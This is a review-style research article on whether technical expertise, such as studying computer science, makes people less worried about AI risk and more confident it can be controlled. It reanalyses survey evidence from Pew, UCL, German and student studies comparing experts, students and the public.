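# Does studying computer science change attitudes toward AI risk? Evidence on technical expertise and optimism about controllability

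## What counts as expertise, risk and controllability

Researchers who study attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) ask people what they expect of the technology, how much they fear it and how tightly governments should restrict it. Many compare people with technical training, such as computer science students, software engineers and AI scientists, with people who have none. A common belief is that the technically trained worry less because they understand how AI systems work and trust engineers to fix whatever goes wrong. Governments and companies take much of their advice about AI from technical experts, so it matters whether this belief is true and, if it is, whether experts worry less because they know more or for some other reason.

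The belief combines three claims: studying computing makes people familiar with AI, familiarity gives them a sense of control, and that sense of control lowers their concern. Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that study builds familiarity, a researcher would test students before and after a course. To show that familiarity gives a sense of control, the researcher would have to measure both in the same people, and ideally change one and see whether the other changes. To show that a sense of control lowers concern, the researcher would have to ask people both how controllable and how bad they think a harm is.

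A survey in which computer scientists are calmer about AI than the public doesn't show that their studies made them calmer, or that they are calmer because they think AI can be controlled. They may have been calmer before they enrolled, which would be a selection effect, or they may see less risk because they see more benefit. People tend to rate a technology they find useful as safe. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2025) describes this pattern in earlier research on gene technology, nuclear energy and other fields. An AI researcher could therefore give low risk ratings out of enthusiasm for what AI can do, without having any view about control. Studying machine learning could also reduce some students' sense of control, because they learn that engineers do not write a neural network's rules by hand and often cannot explain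 why it gave a particular answer.

### Kinds of expertise, risk and control

Technical expertise, meaning skill in building or studying computer systems, covers a wide range of people. A student who has passed a first computing course can write a short program but may never have trained an AI model. A machine learning researcher designs systems that learn patterns from data and has seen how they fail. Either may lack AI safety familiarity, which is knowledge of the arguments and research about how advanced AI could escape human control. A philosopher can have that familiarity without writing code, and an engineer with ten years in speech recognition can lack it. A survey that records only degree or job title will group these people together.

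Risk perception is a person's judgment of how likely and how bad a harm is, and it depends heavily on which harm the person has in mind. Some harms of AI are already present, such as biased hiring software, lost jobs and breaches of privacy. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss. The same person can take one seriously and dismiss the other, so a single measure of "concern about AI" would not capture the difference. In Elsey and Moss's 2023 research on American opinion, which Brauner and colleagues summarise, most people were more troubled by concrete problems such as job loss than by threats to humanity's existence.

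Perceived controllability is the belief that someone can prevent or correct a harm, and it means little without specifying whether that someone is the user, the engineers who build the system, or society acting through laws and regulators. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads chest X-rays, and the program misses tumours in images from one older make of scanner. A radiologist who looks at every image herself may feel sure that she will catch the errors. A software engineer may doubt this, since busy doctors can come to rely on a program's output, but be confident that the developers can find the fault and retrain the program on better images. The same engineer may have no faith that the hospital will report the problem, or that a regulator will make the company withdraw the program in the meantime. If a pollster asked this engineer whether "we" can control the risks of medical AI,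 the answer would depend on whom the engineer took "we" to mean.

Programmers are used to releasing a system, seeing it fail and repairing it. The engineer's confidence also rests on the assumption that this will be possible, which suits X-ray software better than catastrophic risk. It is no reason for confidence about a harm so large that nobody gets a second attempt.

The Swedish risk researcher Lennart Sjöberg reports in *Risk communication between experts and the public* (2007) that people almost always rate a risk as larger for others than for themselves. The difference is large only when they feel they control the risk, as with smoking, drinking and information technology. He sees no reason to expect much difference for nuclear waste, which ordinary citizens don't control. A programmer might therefore feel safe from AI-driven fraud but still think the country is badly exposed to it,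 and a question that doesn't specify whose risk it means could elicit either judgment.

### The psychometric model

Psychologists worked on these problems long before AI became a public issue. Starting in the late 1970s, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and others in the United States developed the psychometric model of risk perception. They asked people to rate the risk of thirty hazards, including nuclear power, handguns, surgery, mountain climbing and spray cans. Participants then rated the same hazards on qualities such as whether the risk is voluntary, how new it is, how much control people have over it and how many people it could kill at once. The researchers then grouped qualities whose ratings rose and fell together across hazards, and treated each group as one underlying dimension.

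Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), the best-known statement of the model, describes hazards mainly along two dimensions. The larger is dread, which is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom they harm. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Controllability is therefore part of dread, and familiarity is a separate dimension. In the 1980s, for example, people saw microwave ovens as unfamiliar but not dreadful, and nuclear war as dreadful although everyone knew what it would do. The model gives no reason to think that people see a hazard as controllable once they know it well. However, it compares hazards with one another, not a person's views before and after a course, so it cannot show how study affects an individual.

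Nuclear power became the standard example of disagreement between experts and the public. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and a group of students both ranked it the riskiest of the thirty hazards, while the experts ranked it twentieth. Slovic's group attributed the gap to different meanings of "risk". *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reports that the experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of people each hazard kills in a year (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the three lay groups. Nuclear power kills few people in an ordinary year, so experts who counted deaths rated it low, while lay people gave weight to possible disasters.

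In that study, experts and lay people gave similar answers when asked directly about control, voluntariness and severity. The experts rated nuclear power as less risky than lay people did, but not as noticeably more controllable. In this case at least, a stronger sense of control does not explain why the experts worried less.

Expertise in a subject can raise concern about one hazard and lower it about a closely related one. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that most radiation specialists consider nuclear power and nuclear waste less dangerous than the public does, but consider medical X-rays and natural radon gas more dangerous.

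### Objections to the contrast between experts and the public

Wright and colleagues reexamined the evidence that experts judge risks more objectively than other people, which researchers had treated as settled for years. They found that the claim of greater accuracy rested on a single study with 15 experts. (Sjöberg (2004), in *Gene Technology in the Eyes of the Public and Experts*, puts the number at 12.) These experts were professional risk analysts, and none could have had specialist knowledge of hazards as varied as nuclear reactors, mountain climbing and spray cans. They also rated 26 of the 30 hazards as riskier than any of the lay groups did, which doesn't fit the idea that experts are unworried. Part of that difference may come from the method. Each participant gave the safest item a score of 10 and scaled the others upward from it, and the experts spread their scores much more widely.

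The objection about specialist knowledge also applies to AI. A machine learning researcher knows how a model learns, but a labour economist is better placed to estimate how many jobs it will replace.

Most later studies found experts less worried than the public. One of them, by Gutteling and Kuttschreuter, asked computer scientists about the "millennium bug", the fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in experts and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed nine studies comparing experts with the public and concluded that social and demographic differences between the groups confounded the more recent results, meaning that those differences could account for the results instead of expertise. If a sample of experts consists mostly of well-paid men, and well-paid men tend to rate all sorts of risks lower, then the experts' training may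 have contributed nothing. This could easily happen in studies of computer scientists, since men outnumber women in the field in many countries.

Sjöberg also criticises the model itself. In his gene technology report, he argues that it explained risk ratings well largely because researchers used averages. Average ratings can show why a population fears nuclear power more than bicycles. When researchers analysed individual answers instead, the model explained only about 20 percent of the variation, down from about 70 percent. The lower figure is the relevant one here, because whether studying computer science changes attitudes is a question about individuals. In his own survey of 469 members of the public and 49 experts, the experts were far more favourable to gene technology. But dread and novelty explained little of how people judged its risks, while trust in science, moral judgments and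 the feeling that the technology interferes with nature explained more.

*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (Sjöberg, 2006) argues that experts perceive most risks much as the public does, in both level and structure, but judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller than the public does. This may support the control hypothesis, since the people who run the safeguards know what the safeguards can do. It could equally reflect loyalty to their own work, or the kind of people who take such jobs. All three explanations give a reason to expect different answers from an engineer who builds AI systems for a living and a second-year student who has only studied them.

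### The knowledge deficit model

The belief that technical study calms people rests on an older idea, the knowledge deficit model, which holds that people fear or oppose a technology because they do not understand it, so teaching them the science would win them over. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) tested this idea in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* by combining 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts held more favourable attitudes toward science, but the correlation was small. It varied little between cultures and more between fields of science and technology.

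The link between knowledge of science and attitudes toward it is weak but very widespread. In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) found it in all but one of 144 countries, for both objective knowledge (what people know when tested) and subjective knowledge (what they believe they know). But these are attitudes toward science in general, and a person can admire science and still be frightened of one of its products. The variation between fields is another reason not to assume the result holds for AI.

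Findings on AI itself are mixed. Huisman and colleagues surveyed 1,041 radiologists and trainees in 54 countries and found that those who knew less about AI were more afraid that it would replace them (cited in Alsalloum, Badr and colleagues, 2026, *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners*). By contrast, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. Brauner and colleagues take this result as a challenge to the deficit model and suggest that a critical mindset makes these people more cautious. The two findings need not conflict, because fearing for one's own job is different from judging what AI will do to society.

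### How surveys measure concern

Most of the evidence comes from rating scales. Respondents pick a number, for example from 1 for "no risk" to 7 for "extreme risk", and researchers compare the averages of different groups. They usually also report a p-value, which is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the groups did not actually differ. By convention, researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that the difference is not due to chance, but in a large survey even a trivial difference can produce one that small.

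The wording of the question matters as much as the scale. If a researcher names the harm and asks, "How concerned are you about bias in hiring software?", the answer is an explicit risk rating. If the researcher instead describes a company that uses a program to rank job applicants and asks how risky that seems, without mentioning bias, the answer is a scenario risk rating. This rating depends on which harms respondents think of and how much those harms worry them.

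Several surveys measure attitudes toward catastrophic risk by asking respondents how strongly they agree with a sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit. The CAIS statement holds that reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction should be a priority worldwide, along with other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

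Agreement with a call to mitigate extinction risk from AI shows that a person wants action, but not how likely they think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred may find that high enough to justify a global effort. Agreement is an even poorer guide to perceived controllability, because a call to mitigate a risk presupposes that somebody can reduce it. Respondents who believe that engineers and governments can control AI therefore have a reason to agree, while those who believe that nobody can may see no point in the effort.

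## How AI experts and the public differ

When researchers ask AI experts and the public the same questions, the experts expect far more good from the technology. The two groups' views are much closer on many of its specific harms and barely differ on several questions about control. In one of the broadest comparisons, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for the nonpartisan Pew Research Center.

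The Pew Research Center surveyed the public through a standing panel recruited from randomly chosen home addresses. Panel members answered between 12 and 18 August 2024, and Pew weighted their answers to match the adult population by sex, education, party and other characteristics. No list of AI experts exists, so Pew compiled one from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found email addresses for 7,933 people who appeared to live in the United States and invited them all. About 13 percent took part, between 14 August and 31 October 2024. Nobody knows the true make-up of the profession, so Pew could not weight the experts' answers, and the results describe only those who replied.

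The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, one of the main meetings for machine learning research, to the AI in Finance Summit and a University of Missouri conference on government policy and law. Some of these experts probably study, sell or regulate AI without building it, so the group isn't limited to people with technical expertise.

### Expected benefits

Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. The gap was wider for AI's effect on how people do their jobs, which 73 percent of the experts and 23 percent of the public expected to be positive. Fifty-one percent of the public and 15 percent of the experts felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 38 percent of each group felt equally concerned and excited. When McClain and colleagues asked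 people about AI's effect on them personally, 76 percent of the experts and 24 percent of the public said it was more likely to benefit than harm them, and a third of the public wasn't sure.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a larger and more international sample. The University College London team emailed 99,516 randomly chosen researchers who had recent AI papers in an online repository, and analysed 4,260 replies from June and July 2024. They repeated some questions from a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, which they used for the public's views. Among researchers, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57 percent of the UK public. Fewer than 1 percent of researchers, but 36 percent of the public, did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's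 lives. The comparison is loose because the researchers worked in 92 countries and answered a year later than the public, though those based in the UK did not differ substantially from the rest.

Both surveys asked about AI in general. *Charting the AI perception gap* (Brauner et al., *AI & Society*, April 2026) reports a survey about particular futures, and most of its respondents lived in Germany. The researchers wrote 71 one-line scenarios of what AI might do or be within ten years, from "creates many jobs" to "considers humans as a threat", and each participant rated a random 15 of them. The analysis covers 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public (the abstract of the 2025 preprint gives 1,110). Participants rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and its "value", meaning how positive or negative it would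 be overall. The researchers converted all the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

On average, the experts rated the scenarios as more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). The average value rating was negative in both groups (−4 among experts and −20 among the public), partly because the list includes many unpleasant futures. Brauner and colleagues describe the differences between the groups as generally small, which fits the wide spread of opinion within each group.

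### Agreement and disagreement about particular harms

Much of the gap between experts and the public closes when a survey asks about specific harms. In Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a chapter of the same report, 55 percent of both groups were highly concerned about bias in AI decisions, and 70 percent of the experts and 66 percent of the public were highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI. The groups still differed widely on two harms. 56 percent of the public but only 25 percent of the experts were highly concerned about job losses, and 57 percent of the public and 37 percent of the experts were highly concerned about a loss of human connection.

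Experts were not more relaxed than the public about every job. For example, 62 percent of experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers over 20 years, compared with 33 percent of the public. This is probably because experts have more faith in self-driving vehicles, since 51 percent of them thought AI could already drive people around better than a human driver, compared with 19 percent of the public. If so, the same belief about what AI can do makes experts more hopeful about transport and more pessimistic about truck-driving jobs, and their views on whether anyone can control AI need not play a part.

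The UCL survey shows a similar pattern. Researchers and the UK public picked the same three harms from a list as the most important: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social interaction.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to write down their biggest worry, and sorted 3,718 answers into about fifty categories. The most common worries were malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and the effect on jobs (7 percent). About 3 percent named existential risk, the category closest to catastrophic risk, and 4 percent named the difficulty of keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control. Only 1.4 percent wrote that nothing worried them.

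O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3 percent figure as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives in the media and in policy. The figure shows that few researchers put this risk first. But the question allowed only one answer, so a researcher who took the risk of extinction very seriously could still have chosen "misinformation" because it is already happening. The figure is therefore no substitute for surveys in which researchers directly estimate the probability of catastrophe.

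Nearly a quarter of the researchers mentioned harm from people using AI maliciously, wrongly, too much or uncritically. An engineer may be able to retrain a model that makes errors, but has much less control over a criminal who uses a working model to write fraudulent emails. A researcher who worries mostly about users might therefore be confident in the technology and still expect a good deal of harm.

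The scenarios in Brauner and colleagues' study show which possible futures experts and the public disagree about. Each pair of ratings below lists the experts' rating first and the public's second.

| What AI does within ten years | Likelihood | Risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls what messages we receive | 65 / 52 | 65 / 56 | −40 / −41 |
| Gives criminals a tool to misuse | 91 / 68 | 78 / 68 | −92 / −66 |
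| Prefers certain groups of people | 67 / 13 | 62 / 38 | −59 / −33 |
| Escapes human control | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −51 / −46 |
| Destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −81 / −43 |
| Decides on medical treatments | 47 / 30 | 13 / 46 | 39 / −15 |
| Acts according to moral concepts | 11 / −32 | 6 / 34 | 46 / −14 |

Experts and the public agree most closely on the value of AI that controls the search for a partner, and almost as closely on AI that controls what messages people receive. Both groups dislike these two uses. They disagree most about AI that acts according to moral concepts, followed by AI that makes society more sustainable, decides on medical treatments or flies aircraft on its own. Experts welcome all four, while the public is lukewarm about sustainability and leans against the other three. Still, the two groups rank all 71 scenarios from good to bad in much the same order,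 with a correlation of 0.86.

The experts see more risk than the public does in some scenarios, including AI that favours certain groups, writes the news, watches people in public or knows everything about them. These all extend what computer systems already do, and the experts also consider most of them more likely than the public does. They see less risk than the public where AI takes over skilled work, such as flying a plane or choosing a treatment. Their optimism may therefore depend a good deal on whether they expect a system to do its job well.

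The expert averages for single scenarios are imprecise. Each expert rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated each one, and a few unusual answers could move an average by several points. The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Experts gave the destruction of humanity a risk rating of 31, less than half their rating for criminal misuse. This low rating probably reflects how unlikely they thought extinction was, since they can hardly have meant that it would be less harmful than crime.

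Another comparison, by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found experts more pessimistic than the public on several subjects. The centre asked both groups whether AI's effects on various parts of life would be more negative than positive. "Tech experts" were more likely than the public to expect AI to harm privacy (79 against 66 percent) and politics and elections (67 against 51), and to worsen wealth inequality (70 against 37). The public was clearly more pessimistic only about employment, at 55 percent against the experts' 43. Experts will therefore appear more optimistic in a survey about AI's overall promise than in one about privacy or inequality.

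### Control by users, companies and governments

In the Pew survey, some of the smallest gaps between experts and the public were on questions about control. If experts worry less because they believe that AI is under control, these gaps should have been the largest. Fifty-five percent of experts and 59 percent of the public had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Fifty-seven percent of experts and 55 percent of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. And 56 percent of experts and about six in ten of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

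These questions cover how well people think companies, individual users and society can control AI. The experts were not much more confident than the public on any of them, even though they were over three times as likely to expect AI to be good for the country. A majority of both groups lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, though the share was somewhat smaller among experts (53 percent, against 62 percent of the public). The experts' optimism therefore does not come from a general trust in the institutions that are supposed to keep AI in check.

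According to the Pew Research Center, similar shares of experts and the public wanted more control over AI in their lives, but this was because 26 percent of the public were unsure, compared with only 4 percent of the experts. Among people with an opinion, about 60 percent of experts and 74 percent of the public wanted more control. Experts were twice as likely to be comfortable with the control they had (38 percent, compared with 19 percent of the public). They were also less likely to think they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives (46 percent, compared with 59 percent). This gives some support to the idea that expertise brings a sense of control, at least as a user, but the difference is modest, and almost half of the experts still felt they had little or no control.

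Pew did not ask whether engineers can technically control AI systems. An expert could believe that they can, but that companies will not spend the time or money to do it. One expert at a private company told Pew's interviewers that companies have "a ton of responsibility", but doubted that this has much effect on what they pursue and how quickly they release it. In the UCL survey, two thirds of researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for their real-world effects, which suggests they think developers have some influence over those effects.

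Brauner and colleagues came closer to the technical question by asking about a scenario in which humans can no longer control AI. Experts considered it unlikely within ten years (−24), while the public considered it likely (18). The two groups rated the outcome itself as almost equally bad. This is the best evidence in these surveys that experts have more confidence in control, but people may dismiss a loss of control either because they trust the safeguards or because they doubt that AI will soon be capable enough to escape human control. The experts were more doubtful than the public that AI would become more intelligent than humans or have a consciousness of its own. They were also slightly more doubtful that AI would always remain subordinate to people at work. These answers are more consistent with doubts about AI's abilities than with trust in the safeguards.

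### How each group weighs risk against benefit

Two people can agree on how risky and how useful a technology is and still disagree about whether it is a good thing, because one of them gives more weight to the risk. To measure this, Brauner and colleagues used regression, a method that estimates how much one quantity changes on average when another changes and everything else in the model stays the same. They averaged each participant's ratings across the 15 scenarios and estimated how the overall value depended on risk and benefit. On the scale from −100 to +100, the August 2025 version of their paper gives these equations:

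Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Among members of the public who see equal benefit in AI, those who rate its risk 10 points higher rate its value 3.6 points lower on average. Among experts, the difference is about 2 points. Experts give benefit about three times as much weight as risk, and the public gives it about twice as much.

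A member of the public can judge AI more harshly than an expert even when both see the same risk and benefit. Suppose both rate AI's risk at 80 and its benefit at 20. The expert's score starts at −10.1, loses 15.6 points for the risk and gains 12.5 for the benefit, which gives about −13. The score for the member of the public starts at −3.6, loses 28.9 points for the risk and gains 14.1 for the benefit, which gives about −18.

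The order reverses when the risk is low. If both give AI a risk of 20 and a benefit of 20, the equations give a value of about −2 for the expert and about +3 for the member of the public, because the experts' equation has a lower starting value. Experts are more positive on average because they see less risk and more benefit. The difference in weighting explains little of this, since putting the experts' own average ratings (a risk of 19 and a benefit of 15) into the public's equation gives a value of about 0, slightly higher than the −4 that experts actually gave.

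Brauner and colleagues suggest that risk may carry less weight with experts because they are more familiar with AI. This would fit the popular belief about technical training, but the study did not test this explanation. The difference between the groups nearly disappeared in a second analysis, which compared scenarios instead of people. Riskier scenarios lost almost as much value for experts as for the public, with weights for risk of −0.483 and −0.504 respectively.

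Experts and the public also differ in how closely they connect AI's risks with its benefits. Among the public, people who saw more benefit in AI saw much less risk, with a correlation of −0.64. Among experts, the correlation was −0.30. Experts therefore appear less likely than the public to rate AI as safe simply because they find it useful, and they more often regard it as both useful and dangerous.

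Bao and colleagues (2025), as summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and sorted scientists and members of the public into types according to the risks and benefits they perceived. The largest group of scientists, 41 percent, saw high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public. About half as many scientists, 21 percent, were simply positive about AI, compared with 4 percent of the public.

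### How much depends on who the experts are

AI experts differ from the public in more than their knowledge of AI. Men made up 81 percent of the UCL sample and 78 percent of the 119 experts in the German study, but just under half of the German public sample. Rowe and Wright warned that differences like this can be mistaken for an effect of expertise.

Among the experts Pew surveyed, 63 percent of men but only 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If the experts had included equal numbers of men and women, answering at the same rates, their overall figure would have been about 50 percent instead of 56, and the gap with the public would have shrunk from 39 points to about 33. The imbalance between the sexes therefore accounts for roughly a sixth of the gap on this question. Even the female experts were more positive than men in the general public, of whom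 22 percent expected a positive effect.

Sex also made a bigger difference among the experts than among the public, where men and women were only 10 points apart. Pew Research Center found the same pattern for specific harms. Female experts worried considerably more than male experts about data misuse, bias and inaccurate information, while most such differences among the public were minimal. A calming effect of training alone would not obviously explain why men and women differ more among experts. Perhaps women in AI more often work on its social effects, or have more experience of being treated unfairly by biased systems. The published figures do not separate these explanations, but they show that survey results on expert opinion depend heavily on which experts are surveyed.

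Another difference is that people who earn their living from AI have a financial reason to hope that it goes well, and perhaps to believe that it will. Among Pew's experts, 60 percent of those at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. In the UCL survey, researchers in firms were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Their salaries may influence their views, they may know more about what companies do about safety, or people who distrust companies may stay in universities. But 46 percent of Pew's industry experts felt they had little or no control over AI in their own lives, almost the same as the 47 percent in universities. Researchers in firms were also slightly more likely than others in the UCL survey to name jobs as their main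 worry.

Experts also use AI far more. By late 2024, 98 percent of Pew's experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among those users, 61 percent of experts and 33 percent of the public found chatbots extremely or very helpful. Experts' enthusiasm could therefore come mostly from good experiences with chatbots, which people without technical training can also have, and owe little to knowing how AI works.

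How researchers recruited the experts may have skewed the results further. Brauner and colleagues began with their own academic contacts, added published authors and conference speakers, and asked them to pass the invitation on. They contacted roughly 450 people, of whom 139 started the survey. The UCL study had a response rate of under 8 percent. People who ignore such emails may be busier, less interested in the social effects of AI or more tired of the debate, and there is no way to tell whether they are more or less worried than those who reply.

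Age, education and income are harder to separate from expertise. The experts in the German study had a median age of 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, and they answered in English while the public answered in German. The researchers asked only the public about education, so they could not compare experts with equally educated lay people. In the UCL sample, 71 percent had a doctorate. Highly educated people tend to have more secure and better-paid jobs, which could by itself make losing work to AI seem less threatening. Jobs are also the subject on which Pew's experts and the public disagreed most about harm. Surveys of students allow a fairer test because they can compare people of similar age and education who differ mainly in what they have studied.

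## Computer science students compared with others

In direct comparisons, computer science students usually rate AI's risks at least as high as other people do. They are also more willing to use AI. That willingness fits the belief that technical training calms people, but the risk ratings do not. The evidence is thin. Some of the studies are very small, and all of them surveyed participants only once, so none can show whether the students' courses changed their views. Only two compare students with other students. The rest compare technical students with museum visitors or the general public, who differ from them in age and much else.

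### Risk ratings for particular applications

*Risk and trust perceptions of the public of Artificial Intelligence applications* (Crockett, Garratt and colleagues, 2020) compared 54 visitors to a science museum in Manchester with 25 science and engineering students at Manchester Metropolitan University. The visitors took part at a school-holiday event for families in October 2019, and the students took part that December. At each session, a researcher presented news stories about AI, on subjects such as medical diagnosis and fake videos, and led a discussion of each. Participants then wrote down whether they would trust the system and rated the risk to themselves from 0 (none) to 10 (high). The table gives each group's median risk rating.

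| Risk to you of ... | Visitors | Students | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting videos posted online | 5 | 7 | 0.052 |
| Trusting an automated diagnosis from a medical image | 5 | 7 | 0.024 |
| Trusting a diagnosis made only by AI | 6 | 8 | 0.021 |
| Relying on AI to protect your devices from hackers | 5 | 5 | 0.298 |
| Letting AI delete emails it classes as malicious | 5 | 5 | 0.267 |
| AI wrongly identifying you as a hacker | 5 | 7 | 0.007 |
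| Following instructions from a voice you trust | 6.5 | 9 | 0.016 |
| AI making power grids more vulnerable to hackers | 5 | 5 | 0.549 |
| Someone hacking a driverless car | 8 | 9 | 0.289 |
| Leaving your personal security to AI | 7 | 8 | 0.298 |

The students' median was higher on seven items and equal on the other three. On four items the p-value is below 0.05, and Crockett and colleagues call these differences significant. But that threshold is meant for a single test, and they ran ten. If two groups do not differ at all, each test still has a 5 percent chance of giving a p-value below 0.05, and the chance that at least one of ten independent tests does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

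The simplest correction for multiple testing is Bonferroni, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 10 = 0.005. The smallest p-value, for AI wrongly identifying someone as a hacker, is 0.0067, so none of the ten differences is significant after the correction.

The Bonferroni correction is strict and can hide real differences. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the smallest p-value with 0.005, the second smallest with 0.010, and so on in steps of 0.005. The four smallest p-values here, 0.0067, 0.0164, 0.0209 and 0.0238, all narrowly miss their thresholds. The study therefore does not establish a difference on any single item.

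Still, ten tests would produce an average of only 0.5 p-values below 0.05 by chance, and Crockett and colleagues found four, all in the same direction. This is weak evidence that the students were somewhat more concerned, because the same 25 students answered all ten questions, and a few very cautious people in such a small group could have raised several medians at once. Nothing in these ratings suggests that the students saw less risk than the visitors.

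The answers about trust were more mixed. Crockett and colleagues asked whether people would trust their safety to a driverless car that had passed a test showing it could not be hacked. Fifty-two percent of students said yes, compared with 37 percent of visitors. Almost equal shares said no (48 percent of students and 46 percent of visitors), and the gap arises because 17 percent of visitors abstained while no students did. The students' percentages fit a group of 21 people, not 25, so probably 11 students said yes and 10 said no.

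Students were more willing than visitors to trust AI to filter malicious email (90 versus 74 percent). They were less willing to trust it to detect fake videos (52 versus 63 percent) or to make a diagnosis from medical images (57 versus 65 percent). Perhaps they knew that spam filters work well and that fake-video detectors lag behind the fakes. If so, technical knowledge raised their trust in some systems and lowered it in others.

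The risk questions asked about the risk "to you". Sjöberg found that people who feel in control of a risk tend to rate it as much smaller for themselves than for others. If computing students felt in control as users of AI, they should have rated their own risk as low, but they did not.

However, the study is a weak test of whether familiarity with AI brings a sense of control, because both groups gave the same median answer, 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, when asked whether they understood how AI works. People who stop at a museum to debate AI may know more about it than most. The debates may also have influenced the answers, since everyone had just heard a researcher and other participants discuss what could go wrong. The visitors and the students may have heard different things.

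### Named risks and described applications

Crockett and colleagues' questions mix uses of AI, such as diagnosis, with specific harms, such as a false accusation of hacking. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) separated the two. Between November 2024 and February 2025 they surveyed 139 people, most of them graduate students, through a private American university. Forty-eight studied computer science, 68 studied data science or data analytics, and 23 studied other subjects.

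Participants first rated their concern about 12 named risks from 1 to 5 (the explicit risk ratings). They then read descriptions of ten AI systems, such as a platform that ranks job applicants and a smart-home assistant that learns its owner's habits. For each system, they gave a scenario risk rating and said how willing they would be to adopt it, again from 1 to 5.

Computer science and data science students were more concerned about the named risks than the other students. Their ratings averaged about 4.0 and 3.7 across the 12 items, compared with about 3.1 for the others, and both differences were significant (p < 0.001 and p = 0.014). The gap was widest for autonomous weapons, which computer science students rated at 4.08 and the others at 2.74. Their ratings for misinformation were nearly the same (4.08 and 3.91).

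In the scenarios, the groups' risk ratings no longer differed significantly, averaging 3.14 for computer science students, 2.83 for data science students and 3.11 for students of other subjects (p = 0.148). The technical students were still significantly more willing to adopt the systems, and field of study accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in willingness.

Yu and colleagues use the term "risk underappreciation" to mean that students in AI-related subjects know AI's risks by name but respond weakly to them in a realistic setting, and want to use the systems anyway. They suggest that technical specialisation gives students confidence and a sense of control over AI, which makes them willing to adopt it whatever the risk. They also mention overconfidence, which their survey could not detect because it did not test what the students knew.

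The numbers support part of this description. The average rating was about 0.8 points lower in the scenarios than in the explicit ratings among computer science students and 0.9 points lower among data science students, but it hardly differed among the others. The technical students' ratings fell further mainly because they started higher. In the scenarios, computer science students saw at least as much risk as students of other subjects. Only data science students had a lower average, and that difference was not significant, although the paper's abstract attributes "lower recognition of risks" in the scenarios to students in AI-related subjects.

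"Underappreciation" also implies that there is a correct rating and that the students fell short of it. But being concerned about a kind of harm is different from judging a product. A student who is very worried about what companies and governments do with personal data may rate privacy at 4 but give one smart-home assistant a 3 because they consider it only moderately risky. These answers are consistent, and they would show underappreciation only if the assistant were more dangerous than the student thought.

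Yu and colleagues did not ask the students whether they themselves, engineers or society could prevent AI's harms, and willingness to adopt AI is a poor measure of that belief. Technical students may be more willing because they expect more benefit, which the survey also did not measure, or because they already use similar tools every day. Men in the sample were also more willing than women to adopt AI (3.55 against 3.26), although men and women did not differ in either kind of risk rating. If the technical groups contained more men, this could explain part of their greater willingness.

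The students also considered risk when deciding what to adopt. They were least willing to adopt the system they considered riskiest, autonomous drones that respond to threats, and most willing to adopt the two they considered safest, a personal assistant and a learning platform that adapts to each student. Since 116 of the 139 participants studied computer science or data science, this pattern must largely describe the technical students.

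The comparison group is the study's main weakness. Its 23 members got the survey link from other participants. Some studied psychology or biology, but others studied information technology, human-computer interaction or game design, so the paper's label "non-technical" is misleading. The group is also too small for precise estimates. Even if it were a random sample, the true average scenario rating of such students could plausibly be from about 2.75 to 3.5.

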